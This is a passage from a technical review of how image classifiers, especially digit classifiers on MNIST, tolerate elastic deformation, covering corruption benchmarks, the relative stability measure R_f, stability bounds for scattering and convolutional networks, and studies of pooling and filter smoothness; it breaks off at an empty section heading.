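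| Network | Clean | Elastic deformation | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise | mCE (VGG16-BN = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 97.8% | 95.9% | 97.3% | 22.9% | 0.75 |
| Swin | 97.6% | 93.7% | 93.3% | 14.2% | 0.83 |
| EfficientNet | 97.8% | 94.4% | 71.5% | 13.4% | 0.91 |
| GoogLeNet | 96.3% | 91.2% | 90.0% | 14.5% | 0.98 |
| VGG16-BN | 97.0% | 94.0% | 86.1% | 11.1% | 1.00 |
| SqueezeNet | 95.7% | 92.1% | 82.2% | 5.7% | 1.10 |
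| RegNet | 97.7% | 93.5% | 59.3% | 7.9% | 1.25 |
| ShuffleNet | 97.3% | 92.7% | 25.7% | 9.4% | 1.55 |
| MnasNet | 97.1% | 93.2% | 0.8% | 10.3% | 1.85 |

Elastic deformation was the second or third mildest of the ten alterations for every network. VGG16-BN lost 3 points of accuracy to it, compared with 86 to impulse noise, which replaces randomly chosen pixels with extreme values. The mCE is a poor guide to how well a network tolerates elastic deformation. MnasNet has by far the worst mCE, but GoogLeNet did worst on deformed characters despite having an mCE slightly better than the reference.

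The deformations were fairly weak. The five levels set the maximum displacement to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 pixels on images 64 pixels wide, which scales to 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8 and 2.6 pixels at the width of an MNIST image. The root-mean-square displacement is smaller, perhaps half the maximum, in which case it exceeds one pixel on the MNIST scale only at the strongest level. The table of settings omits the smoothing width, so anyone who wants to match the deformation has to look in the published code. Impulse noise, by contrast, affects 3% of the pixels at the lowest level and 25% at the highest. The two averages describe only these settings and don't show that bending is inherently easier for a network than noise.

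Preethi and colleagues also ran a test in which no writer appeared in both training and test data. EfficientNet's mCE rose from 0.88 to 1.14, which put it behind the reference, while ConvNeXt's stayed at 0.81. Handwriting tests that have the same writers in both sets can therefore give a misleading ranking. MNIST's standard split into training and test digits already separates the writers.

### Warped digits in RECAP

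*RECAP* proposes a classifier that feeds each image into a fixed random network, records which of the network's 1,024 units respond at similar levels, and picks the digit whose stored pattern matches best. The experiment compares it with four others, all trained on clean MNIST only. One, ESN-Ridge, uses the same random network but computes the answer as a weighted sum of the responses. Another is a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer of 500 units.

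The tables report results for elastic deformation only as relative CE, with AlexNet as the reference. The absolute errors depend on how many points of accuracy AlexNet lost on average over the five strengths. The last two columns show these errors for two assumed losses.

| Classifier | Clean error | Relative CE, elastic | Warped error if AlexNet lost 10 points | Warped error if AlexNet lost 30 points |
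|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 11.7% | 28 | 14.5% | 20.1% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.9% | 30 | 4.9% | 10.9% |
| ESN-Ridge | 6.3% | 38 | 10.1% | 17.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.9% | 93 | 10.2% | 28.8% |
| AlexNet | 2.1% | 100 | 12.1% | 32.1% |

Pattern matching has the best relative score, 28 against the perceptron's 30, but it cannot have the fewest errors. Its clean accuracy is 9.8 points lower than the perceptron's, and its better score could make up that gap only if AlexNet had lost about 490 points, but AlexNet could lose at most 98. Pattern matching makes fewer errors than ResNet-18 only if AlexNet lost more than about 17 points. *RECAP* describes its method as trading clean accuracy for robustness. For elastic deformation, the perceptron has nearly the same relative score without sacrificing as much clean accuracy.

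The two deep networks are also weak baselines. AlexNet kept the image filters it had learned from photographs, and only its remaining layers were trained on digits. The scores also do not rank the alterations by difficulty. The perceptron's scores of 30 for elastic deformation and 100 for brightness cannot be compared directly, because each is relative to AlexNet's loss of accuracy on that alteration.

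### Which MNIST-C?

*RECAP* applies the ImageNet-C alterations to MNIST to make a dataset called MNIST-C. Only six of its 15 alterations are also in Mu and Gilmer's older dataset of the same name: shot noise, impulse noise, glass blur, motion blur, fog and brightness. Elastic deformation is only in *RECAP*'s version. Mu and Gilmer also use only one strength per alteration.

Mu and Gilmer offer an elastic transform outside their main set, but they describe it as applying a random affine transformation to each square patch of the image. This differs from blurring a random field, and its strength has no simple conversion to α and σ. *TestifAI* (2026) uses the MNIST-C code to test the small network LeNet-5 on changes in brightness and zoom, among others. A score "on MNIST-C" is evidence about robustness to bending only if the paper lists an elastic alteration and reports its result separately.

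### The mildest alteration or the most damaging

In de Andrade and colleagues' test on mango leaves, elastic deformation was among the five least damaging of 19 alterations for every network, and the least damaging for one network, Xception. This is probably because many leaf diseases show up as spots and discolouration, which remain visible when the leaf bends.

Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, found the opposite for networks that recognise actions in videos. Elastic deformation reduced accuracy the most of six alterations at the highest severity, leaving every network with less than a tenth of its clean accuracy. On a second set of videos, filmed in kitchens, their best network kept an average of 87% of its clean accuracy over all six alterations and 97% over the other five. These averages imply that it kept about 37% under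 elastic deformation.

Alrasheed and colleagues report the kitchen results both with and without elastic deformation, partly because measuring robustness as a share of clean accuracy penalises strong networks, which have more accuracy to lose. This penalty explains only part of the result, because the best network also had lower absolute accuracy under elastic deformation, at about 29% compared with about 38% for an older version. On clean videos, the best network scored 79% and the older version 64%. Leaving out the elastic results restores the ranking from clean videos and hides this reversal.

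Both groups took their severity levels from ImageNet-C, so "severity 5" alone does not predict the loss of accuracy. Recognising an action can depend on where a hand touches an object, and a local warp disturbs that detail. The rank also depends on which other alterations were tested and how strong the testers made them. Image size matters as well. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier paper on ImageNet-C, found that results on images of 32 by 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger ones. MNIST images are smaller still, so a ranking of alterations from photographs or videos is weak evidence of which will most reduce a digit classifier's accuracy.

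## Telling sensitivity to deformation apart from sensitivity to any change

A warp changes the grey values of many pixels at once. If a network's scores then change, it may be responding to the deformation itself, or it may respond just as strongly to any change of that size. In 2021, Petrini and colleagues proposed controlling for this by adding random noise to the same images, at the same distance in pixel space as the warp, and comparing the two responses. Noise has no geometric structure, so the response to it measures the network's sensitivity to arbitrary changes.

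### Definitions of D_f, G_f and R_f

Let f(x) be the network's list of ten scores for image x, τx the warped image, x + η the image with noise added, and z another test image. The three quantities are

D_f = ⟨‖f(τx) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x) − f(z)‖²⟩,

G_f = ⟨‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x) − f(z)‖²⟩,

R_f = D_f / G_f.

The angle brackets stand for a typical value over the test images and over the random warps, noise or second images. D_f and G_f have the same denominator, the typical squared difference between the outputs for two different test images, so multiplying all of a network's scores by ten leaves both unchanged. If D_f is 0.02, a warp moves the output about 14% as far as swapping the image for another one would, since √0.02 ≈ 0.14.

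Low values mean a stable output in all three cases. R_f is usually called relative stability, which is confusing because R_f falls as the network becomes more stable. Some later papers call it relative sensitivity.

### Measuring them on digits

Petrini and colleagues' procedure, applied to MNIST, runs as follows.

1. Train several copies of the network from different random starting weights.
2. Take 500 test images and warp them with random fields from the sine series, at a displacement of one pixel.
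3. Record the squared change in the output for each warped image.
4. Find the typical pixel distance between the warped images and their originals. Draw random noise of exactly that length, add it to the unwarped images, and record the squared change again.
5. Record the squared difference between the outputs for pairs of different test images.
6. Take the median of each set of values and compute D_f, G_f and R_f.
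7. Average the logarithms of the results over the copies.

Noise of a fixed length in a random direction is almost the same as independent Gaussian noise on every pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the standard deviation per pixel is the length divided by 28, the square root of 784. If a typical warp changes a digit by a Euclidean distance of 5.6 in pixel space, the matching noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale where 1 is the difference between ink and background.

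Medians limit the influence of a few images with extreme changes. Petrini and colleagues repeated the analysis with means and reached the same conclusions. Averaging the logarithms of R_f similarly limits the influence of extreme values, because R_f can differ between copies by a large factor. For example, the ordinary average of 0.01 and 0.1 is 0.055, while averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 0.032.

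Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a layer to a common mean and spread. Before training, the means and spreads stored in a network that uses it are still placeholders, so the tester has to let the network compute them from the current batch of images.

### Two networks with equal D_f

Here are two invented networks with the same response to warps.

| | Squared change, warp | Squared change, noise | Squared difference, other image | D_f | G_f | R_f |
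|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Network B | 2 | 40 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Classifier A's output changes little under a warp, but it changes just as little under noise, so there is no evidence that A has learned anything specific to deformations. Classifier B's squared response to noise is twenty times its squared response to a warp that changes the pixels by the same amount, so its tolerance is specific to deformations.

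This doesn't make B better at reading warped digits, because an answer changes only when another score overtakes the top one. If the output moves by a distance s, the top score's lead shrinks by at most √2 × s. A squared change of 2 means s = √2, so the lead shrinks by at most 2. Any digit on which the top score led by 3 therefore keeps its label in both networks. On noisy digits A may well do better. R_f shows which kind of change affects a network's output less, but a tester still needs the degradation curve to know how many answers are right.

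### R_f before and after training

Petrini and colleagues measured R_f in two families of deep convolutional networks, ResNet and EfficientNet, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With random starting weights, R_f was close to 1 on all four datasets, so the convolutional design alone gave these networks no special tolerance to bending. After training, R_f was generally between 0.01 and 0.1. The networks had trained on randomly shifted and mirrored images, which affected R_f only mildly.

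Simpler networks behaved differently. In a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 64 units, R_f started near 1 and rose with training. Each unit in such a network takes input from every value in the layer below, and the design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. For LeNet, an early design with two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, R_f reached about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other sets, including MNIST.

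Training can also change R_f when a network's design stays the same. Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, trained very wide fully connected networks in two regimes. In the feature-learning regime, with small starting weights, the units change a great deal and pick out features of the data. In the "lazy" regime, with large starting weights, each weight barely changes. On all three image sets, including MNIST, the lazy networks had a consistently lower R_f and made fewer test errors. They attribute this to feature learning leaving a fully connected network with only a few distinct kinds of unit, which makes its output less smooth along deformations. This is better evidence for a link between R_f and error than a comparison of unrelated designs, although the two regimes differ in more than R_f.

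### Does R_f predict test error?

On CIFAR-10, Petrini and colleagues compared 15 network designs, with five trained copies of each, and found that the test error on unaltered photographs followed

error ≈ 0.2 √R_f.

An R_f of 0.1 corresponds to an error of about 6%, and an R_f of 0.01 to 2%. The correlation between the logarithms of error and R_f was 0.97. It was only 0.62 for D_f, so the response to warps alone predicted error much less well. For G_f it was −0.85, so the more accurate networks were more sensitive to noise.

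The result is weaker on digits. In the table below, SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers, and Tiny ImageNet contains downsized photographs from 200 classes.

| Image set | Correlation of error with R_f | With D_f | With G_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.75 | 0.71 | −0.43 |
| SVHN | 0.81 | 0.87 | −0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.62 | −0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.94 | 0.72 | −0.68 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.69 | −0.66 |

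On MNIST, R_f predicts error slightly better than D_f, and on SVHN slightly worse, but neither difference means much. If the digit results also cover about 15 networks, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.75 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9, and the interval around 0.71 is almost the same. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because several of the networks are closely related. On CIFAR-10, the intervals for R_f (0.91 to 0.99) and D_f (0.16 to 0.86) don't overlap.

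So dividing by the response to noise clearly helps on CIFAR-10 but adds little on digits. Sensitivity to noise, G_f, correlates only weakly with error on digits, so dividing by it cannot improve the prediction much. The interval around −0.43 for MNIST includes zero, so the finding that accurate networks are more sensitive to noise is not secure there.

The small number of errors on MNIST may also weaken every correlation in the MNIST row. If a network misreads 40 of the 10,000 test digits, that count could vary by about six errors, or 16%, by chance. This can hide real differences between modern networks, which all make few errors.

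### LeNet reads digits well with R_f above 1

If the CIFAR-10 formula held for MNIST, an R_f above 1 would imply an error above 20%, but small LeNet-style convolutional networks misclassify only about 1% of MNIST digits. The factor of 0.2 is therefore specific to CIFAR-10, and the same R_f value can't be interpreted the same way on different image sets.

LeNet also shows that a network can classify ordinary digits without learning any special tolerance to deformation. This is possible on MNIST because its digits share one position and size, and the training set already contains many variants of each shape. Photographs of animals and vehicles vary far more, so a network that cannot ignore changes of shape is less likely to have been trained on an image similar to a new one.

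An R_f above 1 doesn't show that LeNet fails on warped digits either. The ratio can be high because G_f is low, and faint noise is easy to suppress on MNIST's nearly black-and-white images. A hypothetical network with D_f = 0.01 and G_f = 0.005 has an R_f of 2, yet its output changes less than network B's under both warps and noise. A tester who publishes R_f should therefore publish D_f and G_f too.

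### More training images

Petrini and colleagues trained new networks on subsets of the training data, using the same number of training steps each time. On CIFAR-10, R_f began to fall only after about 1,000 images, and then fell steadily. ResNet's decline was compatible with 1/P over part of the range, where P is the number of training images. The same was true on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. If R_f is proportional to 1/P, going from 6,000 to 60,000 digits would cut it to a tenth. EfficientNet's R_f fell more slowly and did not follow this rule.

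R_f can fall without the response to warps, D_f, getting smaller. In these experiments G_f always rose with P, while D_f rose in some cases and fell in others. If more data raised D_f from 0.02 to 0.04 and G_f from 0.2 to 0.8, R_f would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 even though the response to warps had doubled.

### The stripe model

The 1/P rule comes from the stripe model, an artificial task introduced in *How isotropic kernels perform on simple invariants* (Paccolat, Spigler and Wyart, 2020). Each data point is a list of d random numbers, and its label, +1 or −1, depends on only one of them, so the labels form parallel stripes when the data are plotted. The other d − 1 numbers correspond to deformations of an image, because changing them doesn't affect the label.

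A network learns which numbers matter from their correlation with the labels in the training set. The irrelevant numbers have no true correlation with the labels, but in a sample of P points they show a chance correlation of about 1/√P, or 0.01 for 10,000 points. Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2020), in *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*, showed that this error carries over to the weights of a network with one hidden layer. When the starting weights are very small, the ratio λ of the size of the weights on the informative number to that of the weights on the others grows in proportion to √P.

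In this task R_f compares noise in the irrelevant directions with noise of equal length in all directions. For a single linear unit it is easy to compute:

R_f = d / (λ² + d − 1).

| λ | R_f for d = 30 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.0030 |
| 200 | 0.00075 |

Before training, all the weights are about equally large, so λ = 1 and R_f = 1. Once λ is large, doubling it cuts R_f to a quarter. Doubling λ takes four times as many training points, so R_f ∝ 1/P. Petrini and colleagues trained networks on this task with d = 30 and found the predicted slope.

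The stripe model also allows a direct intervention. Paccolat, Spigler and Wyart compressed the irrelevant directions of the data by a factor λ before training a classifier with a fixed measure of similarity, and the error fell by a factor of

λ^(2(d−1)/(3d−3+ξ)),

where ξ depends on the similarity measure. With d = 30 and ξ = 1, compressing by 10 lowers the error to about 22% of its former value. In this task, then, insensitivity to irrelevant changes does cause better performance.

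However, the model does not reproduce the square root in the CIFAR-10 formula. For d = 30, error falls as R_f to the power 0.33 if only the compression varies, and as R_f to the power 0.67 if the training set grows. Real deformations are also harder to ignore than a fixed set of coordinates, because the pixels that a bend changes depend on where the strokes are.

The evidence that handwriting works similarly is indirect. Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues trained a 16-layer convolutional network on MNIST and found that, as in the stripe model, its error fell faster with the training set size P when the weights could change freely than in the lazy regime. For fully connected networks on images, the error falls faster in the lazy regime.

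### Why accurate networks might be more sensitive to noise

Petrini and colleagues propose that an accurate network needs its output to change steeply at the border between two classes, which raises G_f, its sensitivity to noise. This contradicts the common assumption that a good classifier should respond little to both noise and small deformations.

In the stripe model, two training points with opposite labels might lie on either side of a border, 0.2 apart in the informative direction and 3 apart in the irrelevant ones. A network that ignores the irrelevant directions has to change its output from −1 to +1 over a distance of 0.2, so its slope is 10 along the whole border, including places without training data. A network that uses all directions can spread the same change over a distance of about 3, with a slope of only 0.67. It fits both points but locates the border less precisely. A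 low R_f thus leads to steep borders, which increase both accuracy and sensitivity to noise.

In *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) added noise to the CIFAR-10 images to test the objection that networks never have to learn to ignore noise because the benchmark images contain almost none. Error still rose with D_f and R_f and fell with G_f. They attribute the sensitivity to noise to the way it accumulates as successive layers pool their inputs. This mechanism is different from steep borders, but both could operate.

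Other groups have found the opposite relation between noise and accuracy. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) examined thousands of fully connected networks on four image sets and found that those less sensitive to tiny input changes had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extends the finding to convolutional networks, where lower sensitivity to random changes goes with lower test loss, which penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones.

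Part of the conflict comes from what the groups measured. Novak and colleagues used the network's probabilities, which a final step computes from the raw scores so that they add up to 1, and they report that raw scores predicted performance less well. Probabilities hardly change once a network is confident. For example, with two classes, multiplying all the scores by five so that the top score's lead grows from 2 to 10 makes the raw scores five times as sensitive but the probabilities about 460 times less sensitive. D_f and G_f, which are computed from raw scores, do not change. Novak and colleagues also considered infinitesimal changes, whereas the noise in G_f is as large as a one-pixel warp. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Petrini and colleagues found that the response to noise stops following the simple rule for tiny changes when the noise has a length of about 1.

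The effect of training on noise sensitivity also varies between types of network. *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025) reports that training made spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses, less sensitive to random input changes, more so on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. *ConwayNet* (2026) follows two networks through training on datasets in the MNIST format. The plain network lost less accuracy to noise the longer it trained. In a version where neighbouring units suppress each other, the loss grew from 2.1 to 6.2 points on KMNIST, because accuracy on clean characters rose while accuracy on noisy ones stayed nearly constant. It would therefore be too strong to say that better classifiers are generally more sensitive to noise.

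### Correlation and cause

The 15 networks on CIFAR-10 differ in depth, number of weights, internal connections and whether they were pretrained on ImageNet. Any of these differences could lower both R_f and the error. Petrini and colleagues did not reduce R_f while holding everything else fixed, so their correlation cannot show that reducing R_f would make a network more accurate.

*How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024), a later paper from the same group in Lausanne, suggests a common cause. It uses artificial data in which each class produces a few large features and each of these produces smaller ones, with blank space between them. Small features can shift within the blank space without changing the class, much as the strokes of a digit can. Different groups of small features can also stand for the same large feature, like synonyms. The networks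 stopped responding to shifts and to exchanged synonyms at about the same number of training examples, and their test error also dropped at that point.

In Tomasini and Wyart's explanation, all the shifted and exchanged versions of a large feature have the same correlation with the class. Once the training set is big enough for this correlation to stand out from chance, the network can group these versions together. This grouping produces both tolerance to deformation and low error, and a low R_f is a sign that it has happened. Forcing R_f down by other means might not lower the error. Tomasini and Wyart have not tested the prediction on real images, because the test requires a way to replace small parts of a picture with equivalents, and they had no established method for measuring a network's response to that.

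## Finding where a network's tolerance comes from

R_f describes a network's final scores, so it can show that a network tolerates bending but not which part of the network is responsible. The tolerance may come from built-in averaging, from the shape of the learned filters, or from how later layers combine the filters' outputs. Mathematical results establish how much tolerance averaging can guarantee, and experiments on trained networks help separate the effects of the filters from those of the later layers.

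### A bound on the change in a representation

Each layer of a network turns the image x into a new list of numbers, its representation Φ(x). Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, introduced a precise notion of stability for representations. In the form that Bietti and Mairal use, there must be two constants, C₁ and C₂, such that for every image

‖Φ(x^τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ (C₁ ‖∇τ‖∞ + C₂ ‖τ‖∞) ‖x‖.

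Here ‖τ‖∞ is the farthest the field moves any point, ‖∇τ‖∞ is the largest rate at which the shift changes between neighbouring points, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared grey values.

If a 9 slides two pixels right, the shift is the same everywhere, so ‖∇τ‖∞ is 0 and only the second term remains. If instead the top of the 9 moves one pixel left and the bottom, 16 pixels lower, moves one pixel right, with the shift changing evenly in between, then ‖τ‖∞ is 1 and ‖∇τ‖∞ is 2/16, or 0.125.

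A digit classifier needs a small C₂, because the position of a digit hardly affects which digit it is. But it should not ignore bending altogether, because bending can turn a 1 into a 7. Joan Bruna and Mallat give the same example in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012).

The raw image does not satisfy the bound. The thinner a stroke is, the smaller the shift that moves all its ink to new places, so no single C₂ works for every image.

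The theorems below also require ‖∇τ‖∞ to be at most 1/2, which ensures that the deformation is invertible. For the sine series with c = 3, the strongest squeeze in a typical field is about 0.44 at a displacement of one pixel, and ‖∇τ‖∞ is at least that large. At two pixels, ‖∇τ‖∞ is at least 0.88, so the theorems cover only the weaker deformations in the useful test range.

### A network with fixed filters

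Mallat proved a bound of this kind for the scattering transform, a network that uses wavelets instead of learned filters. Wavelets are short wave patterns, each with one width and one direction.

1. Slide every wavelet over the image and record how well it matches at each place.
2. Take the modulus of the result, its size without its sign or phase. This removes the rapid oscillation and leaves a smoother map of where the image contains strokes of that width and direction.
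3. Average each map over a window.
4. To recover detail that the averaging loses, apply the wavelets again to the maps from step 2, take the modulus and average.

Because of the averaging, small shifts barely change the output. The modulus never enlarges a difference, since | |a| − |b| | ≤ |a − b|. The wavelets provide the tolerance to stretching. Stretching a pattern of stripes with a period of 2 pixels by 5% makes the period 2.1 pixels, so after 20 pixels the original and stretched patterns are half a period apart. A transform that measures exact frequencies over a large image distinguishes the two. A wavelet spans only a few stripes and responds to a broad band of frequencies, so its response to both is almost the same. The drawback, as *Classification with Invariant Scattering Representations* (2011) explains, is that the modulus loses the exact frequencies within each octave.

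*Random dyadic shift scattering* (2026) gives explicit constants for the averaging step in one dimension. If the window has width 2^J, the deformation changes the average by at most

3ε + 2 · 2^(−J) ‖φ′‖₁ ‖τ‖∞

times the size of the signal, where ε is the largest gradient and ‖φ′‖₁ depends on the shape of the window. For a Gaussian window it is about 0.8. With ε = 0.1 and a largest shift of one pixel, the limit is 0.5 for a window of 8 pixels and 0.4 for one of 16. Widening the window reduces only the part due to the shift.

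Bruna and Mallat put standard classifiers on top of scattering features and matched or beat the best results of the time on MNIST and on USPS, a set of digits from US mail. A classifier can therefore read digits well without learned filters. Both tests used ordinary digits, so the results do not measure accuracy on warped ones.

### What patch size and depth do

Bietti and Mairal extended the theory to a design closer to ordinary convolutional networks. Each layer takes a small patch around every point, applies a non-linear function to it and averages the results with a Gaussian. For n layers, the bound becomes

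(C₁(1 + n) ‖∇τ‖∞ + (C₂/σₙ) ‖τ‖∞) ‖x‖,

where σₙ is the width of the averaging in the last layer.

The proof moves the deformation through the network one layer at a time. A pure shift can be applied before or after a layer with the same result, but for a smooth deformation the order matters slightly. Each layer therefore adds an error proportional to ‖∇τ‖∞, which is why n appears in the first term. The displacement remains until the last averaging, so a wide σₙ reduces the second term.

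C₁ also depends on the patch size κ, measured relative to the averaging in the layer before. For images it grows as κ³. Smaller patches require more layers to reach the same final width, but the number of layers scales only as 1/log κ, so the whole factor is proportional to κ³/log κ. Going from κ = 3 to κ = 7 multiplies it by about seven. According to the theory, many layers with small patches are therefore better than a few layers with large ones.

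A network's scores can change a lot even when its representation is stable. If the final score is a weighted sum f of the representation, it can change by as much as ‖f‖ times the change in the representation, where ‖f‖ is the size of the weights, and training can make these weights large. Bietti and Mairal's bound for ordinary trained networks contains the product of each layer's largest amplification factor, which can also be large.

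### One handwritten 5 and its deformed copies

Bietti and Mairal tested the theory on Infinite MNIST. They compared one reference 5 with four kinds of image, in sets of 20: deformed copies, copies both deformed and shifted, other 5s from the training set, and training digits with any label. Their measure was the average of

‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖Φ(x)‖.

The two-layer network had no trained weights, because the similarity between two images was computed directly from the network's design. The experiment therefore measures the tolerance that the design provides before any learning.

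The copies with small deformations and shifts were closest to the reference, followed by the other 5s and then the other digits. Adding a shift to a deformation always increased the distance. The increase was smaller when the last layer averaged over a wider area and kept correspondingly fewer positions (every third or fifth) than when it kept them all. Enlarging the patches from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 or 7 by 7 could move the deformed copies farther from the reference. Both effects agree with the bound.

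The distance also grew almost in proportion to the strength α, but this is weaker evidence. Infinite MNIST adds α times a fixed pattern to the original, so the pixel distance is exactly proportional to α. Any representation that responds smoothly to small pixel changes would therefore show nearly proportional growth, whether or not it had a special tolerance to bending.

The experiment also does not test the size of the bound. The main network's final averaging has a width of about 7 pixels, and C₂ is about 5 for a Gaussian in two dimensions, so a displacement of one pixel adds about 0.7 ‖x‖ to the bound. The network's non-linear function amplifies differences, which by Bietti and Mairal's account multiplies the bound by 5.6, to about 4 ‖x‖. Two representations in this network cannot differ by more than 2 ‖x‖, so a bound of 4 ‖x‖ rules nothing out. The bound is useful for comparing designs,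 but not for predicting how far a particular digit's representation will move.

Bietti and Mairal (2019) compared the neural tangent kernel, which describes an extremely wide network trained in the lazy regime, with the kernel for a network that trains only its last layer. The bound for the neural tangent kernel contains the square root of the deformation's gradient size, ‖∇τ‖∞, as well as ‖∇τ‖∞ itself. Cutting the gradient from 0.04 to 0.01 reduces a linear term to a quarter but a square-root term only to half, so the bound allows the weakest deformations to have a disproportionately large effect.

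The square root comes from the ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A tiny change in the image can switch a unit on or off, which abruptly changes the effect of adjusting the weights below it. On the digits, distances for the neural tangent kernel did rise faster at small deformations, and they were generally larger. But the theory predicts the same square-root growth for any small change to the image, including noise, so the result indicates a less smooth representation rather than a specific weakness to bending. But Bietti and Mairal also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, the neural tangent kernel can approximate a wider range of functions.

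### Trained networks with and without pooling

A pooling layer replaces each small block of values by its average or its maximum. It was long the standard explanation for tolerance to small deformations, yet many later networks work well without pooling between their convolutional layers. Ruderman and colleagues examined this in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. For the representation r at each layer, they measured

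d(r(x), r(x^τ)) / median d(r(x), r(y)),

where d is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two representations and not on their lengths, and x and y are different images. A value of 1 means that the warped copy is as far from the original as an unrelated photograph typically is. They averaged over 128 images and trained every network from five random starts.

Ruderman and colleagues compared five ways of halving the resolution in networks trained on CIFAR-10: keeping one value from each 2 by 2 block, taking the maximum, taking the average, and using two kinds of learned filter that move two pixels at a time. Before training, the choice had a large effect on sensitivity to deformation, and networks with max-pooling were less sensitive than those without pooling. After training, the differences had almost vanished at every layer. The networks with pooling had become more sensitive,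 which the researchers interpret as training correcting an excess of stability. On ImageNet, networks with max-pooling and those with one kind of learned filter also had similar sensitivity after training.

They trace the learned part of the tolerance to smoother filters. A smooth filter acts like a coarser filter combined with a blur, so it has some of the effect of a pooling layer. They measure smoothness by summing the absolute differences between neighbouring weights and dividing by the sum of the absolute weights. The result is 0.5 for a 3 by 3 filter whose rows are all (1, 2, 1), and 1.5 if the rows are all (−1, 2, −1), which detects a thin vertical line. Randomly initialised filters average about 1.87.

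Three experiments support this explanation:

- Blurring the random filters of an untrained network made it less sensitive to deformation.
- In their artificial tasks with warped MNIST digits, stronger warps led to smoother filters after training.
- On both sets of photographs, training made the filters smoother in every design.

The first result comes from an intervention and shows that smooth filters are enough to produce some stability. The second, the only one with digits, shows that the demands of the task affect the filters. The third is a correlation in trained networks. When Ruderman and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 photographs random labels, each design kept its own pattern of stability instead of converging with the others. The convergence therefore depends on labels that are related to the images.

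### Is pooling unnecessary?

Ruderman and colleagues' experiments support the claim that pooling layers placed between convolutions are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for appropriate stability. Their paper's title makes this claim about pooling in general. However, all their networks, including those described as having no pooling, ended by averaging every feature over the whole image. This averaging controls the displacement term in Bietti and Mairal's bound. All the networks also reduced their resolution step by step, and smooth filters are a form of averaging too. The results therefore do not show that a network could be appropriately stable without averaging over positions.

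Pooling did provide stability before training. Ruderman and colleagues call it insufficient for "appropriate" stability only because training then changed the pattern of stability, and they treat the pattern after training as the right one for the task. They did not test whether forcing a network to keep its original stability would make it less accurate.

They also did not compare the warps with noise of equal size. Petrini and colleagues found that sensitivity to noise rises with the amount of training data, so the pooled networks may have become more sensitive to changes in general, not just to bending. The need for stability also depends on the task, so a result from photographs may not hold for centred digits.

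### Averaging over positions or combining channels

A convolutional layer applies many filters, each of which produces a map called a channel. Tomasini and colleagues distinguish two ways a convolutional network can lose sensitivity to deformation. Spatial pooling averages a channel over neighbouring positions, either in a pooling layer or through a filter with nearly equal weights. Channel pooling combines different channels. For example, if one filter detects an upright stroke and another detects the same stroke tilted by ten degrees, a unit that adds their outputs responds similarly to both strokes.

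Near any point, a smooth deformation is approximately a shift plus some stretching, rotation and shear. Spatial pooling makes the network tolerant to the shift, and channel pooling can do the same for the other changes if the network has learned suitable sets of filters.

To separate the effects of spatial and channel pooling, Tomasini and colleagues randomly shuffled the connections between the channels of successive layers without changing the weights inside any filter, which destroys channel pooling but preserves spatial pooling. They measured relative stability at every layer before and after shuffling. Shuffling would make no difference if spatial pooling explained everything, whereas relative stability would stop improving from layer to layer in the shuffled network if channel pooling did.

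In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the result lay between these extremes, so both mechanisms contribute. The smoothness of the filters is consistent with this. In an 11-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the filters in layers 2 to 6 became smooth during training, but those in layers 1, 7 and 8 did not, and shuffling made the largest difference at those three layers. On ImageNet, the filters became smooth in every layer except the first.

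The size of the gap is an imprecise measure of channel pooling. Shuffling gives a layer combinations of inputs that did not occur in training, so it disrupts everything that depends on matching channels, including the recognition of larger shapes.

Tomasini and colleagues also studied spatial pooling in isolation, using artificial images with two bright pixels on an empty background. In one task, the network had to decide whether the pixels were closer together than a given distance. Moving each pixel by one position rarely changed the answer. Trained networks solved the task with nearly uniform filters, and shuffling the channels made almost no difference.

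In this simple case, suppose one bright pixel has spread over a width A by a given layer. If the filters move one pixel at a time, the response to deformation falls as 1/A² and the response to noise rises as A. Their ratio therefore falls as 1/A³, so doubling A improves relative stability by a factor of eight. If each filter moves by its own width, so that the patches do not overlap, doubling A only halves the response to deformation, and relative stability improves by a factor of four.

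Random noise has positive and negative values that would largely cancel in an average, but the first ReLU removes most of the negative ones, so the remaining positive values add up in the later layers. Like MNIST digits, the two-pixel images have bright marks on a dark background, but they have no strokes that could bend, so they can't show how much a digit network relies on channel pooling.

### When a network tolerates too much

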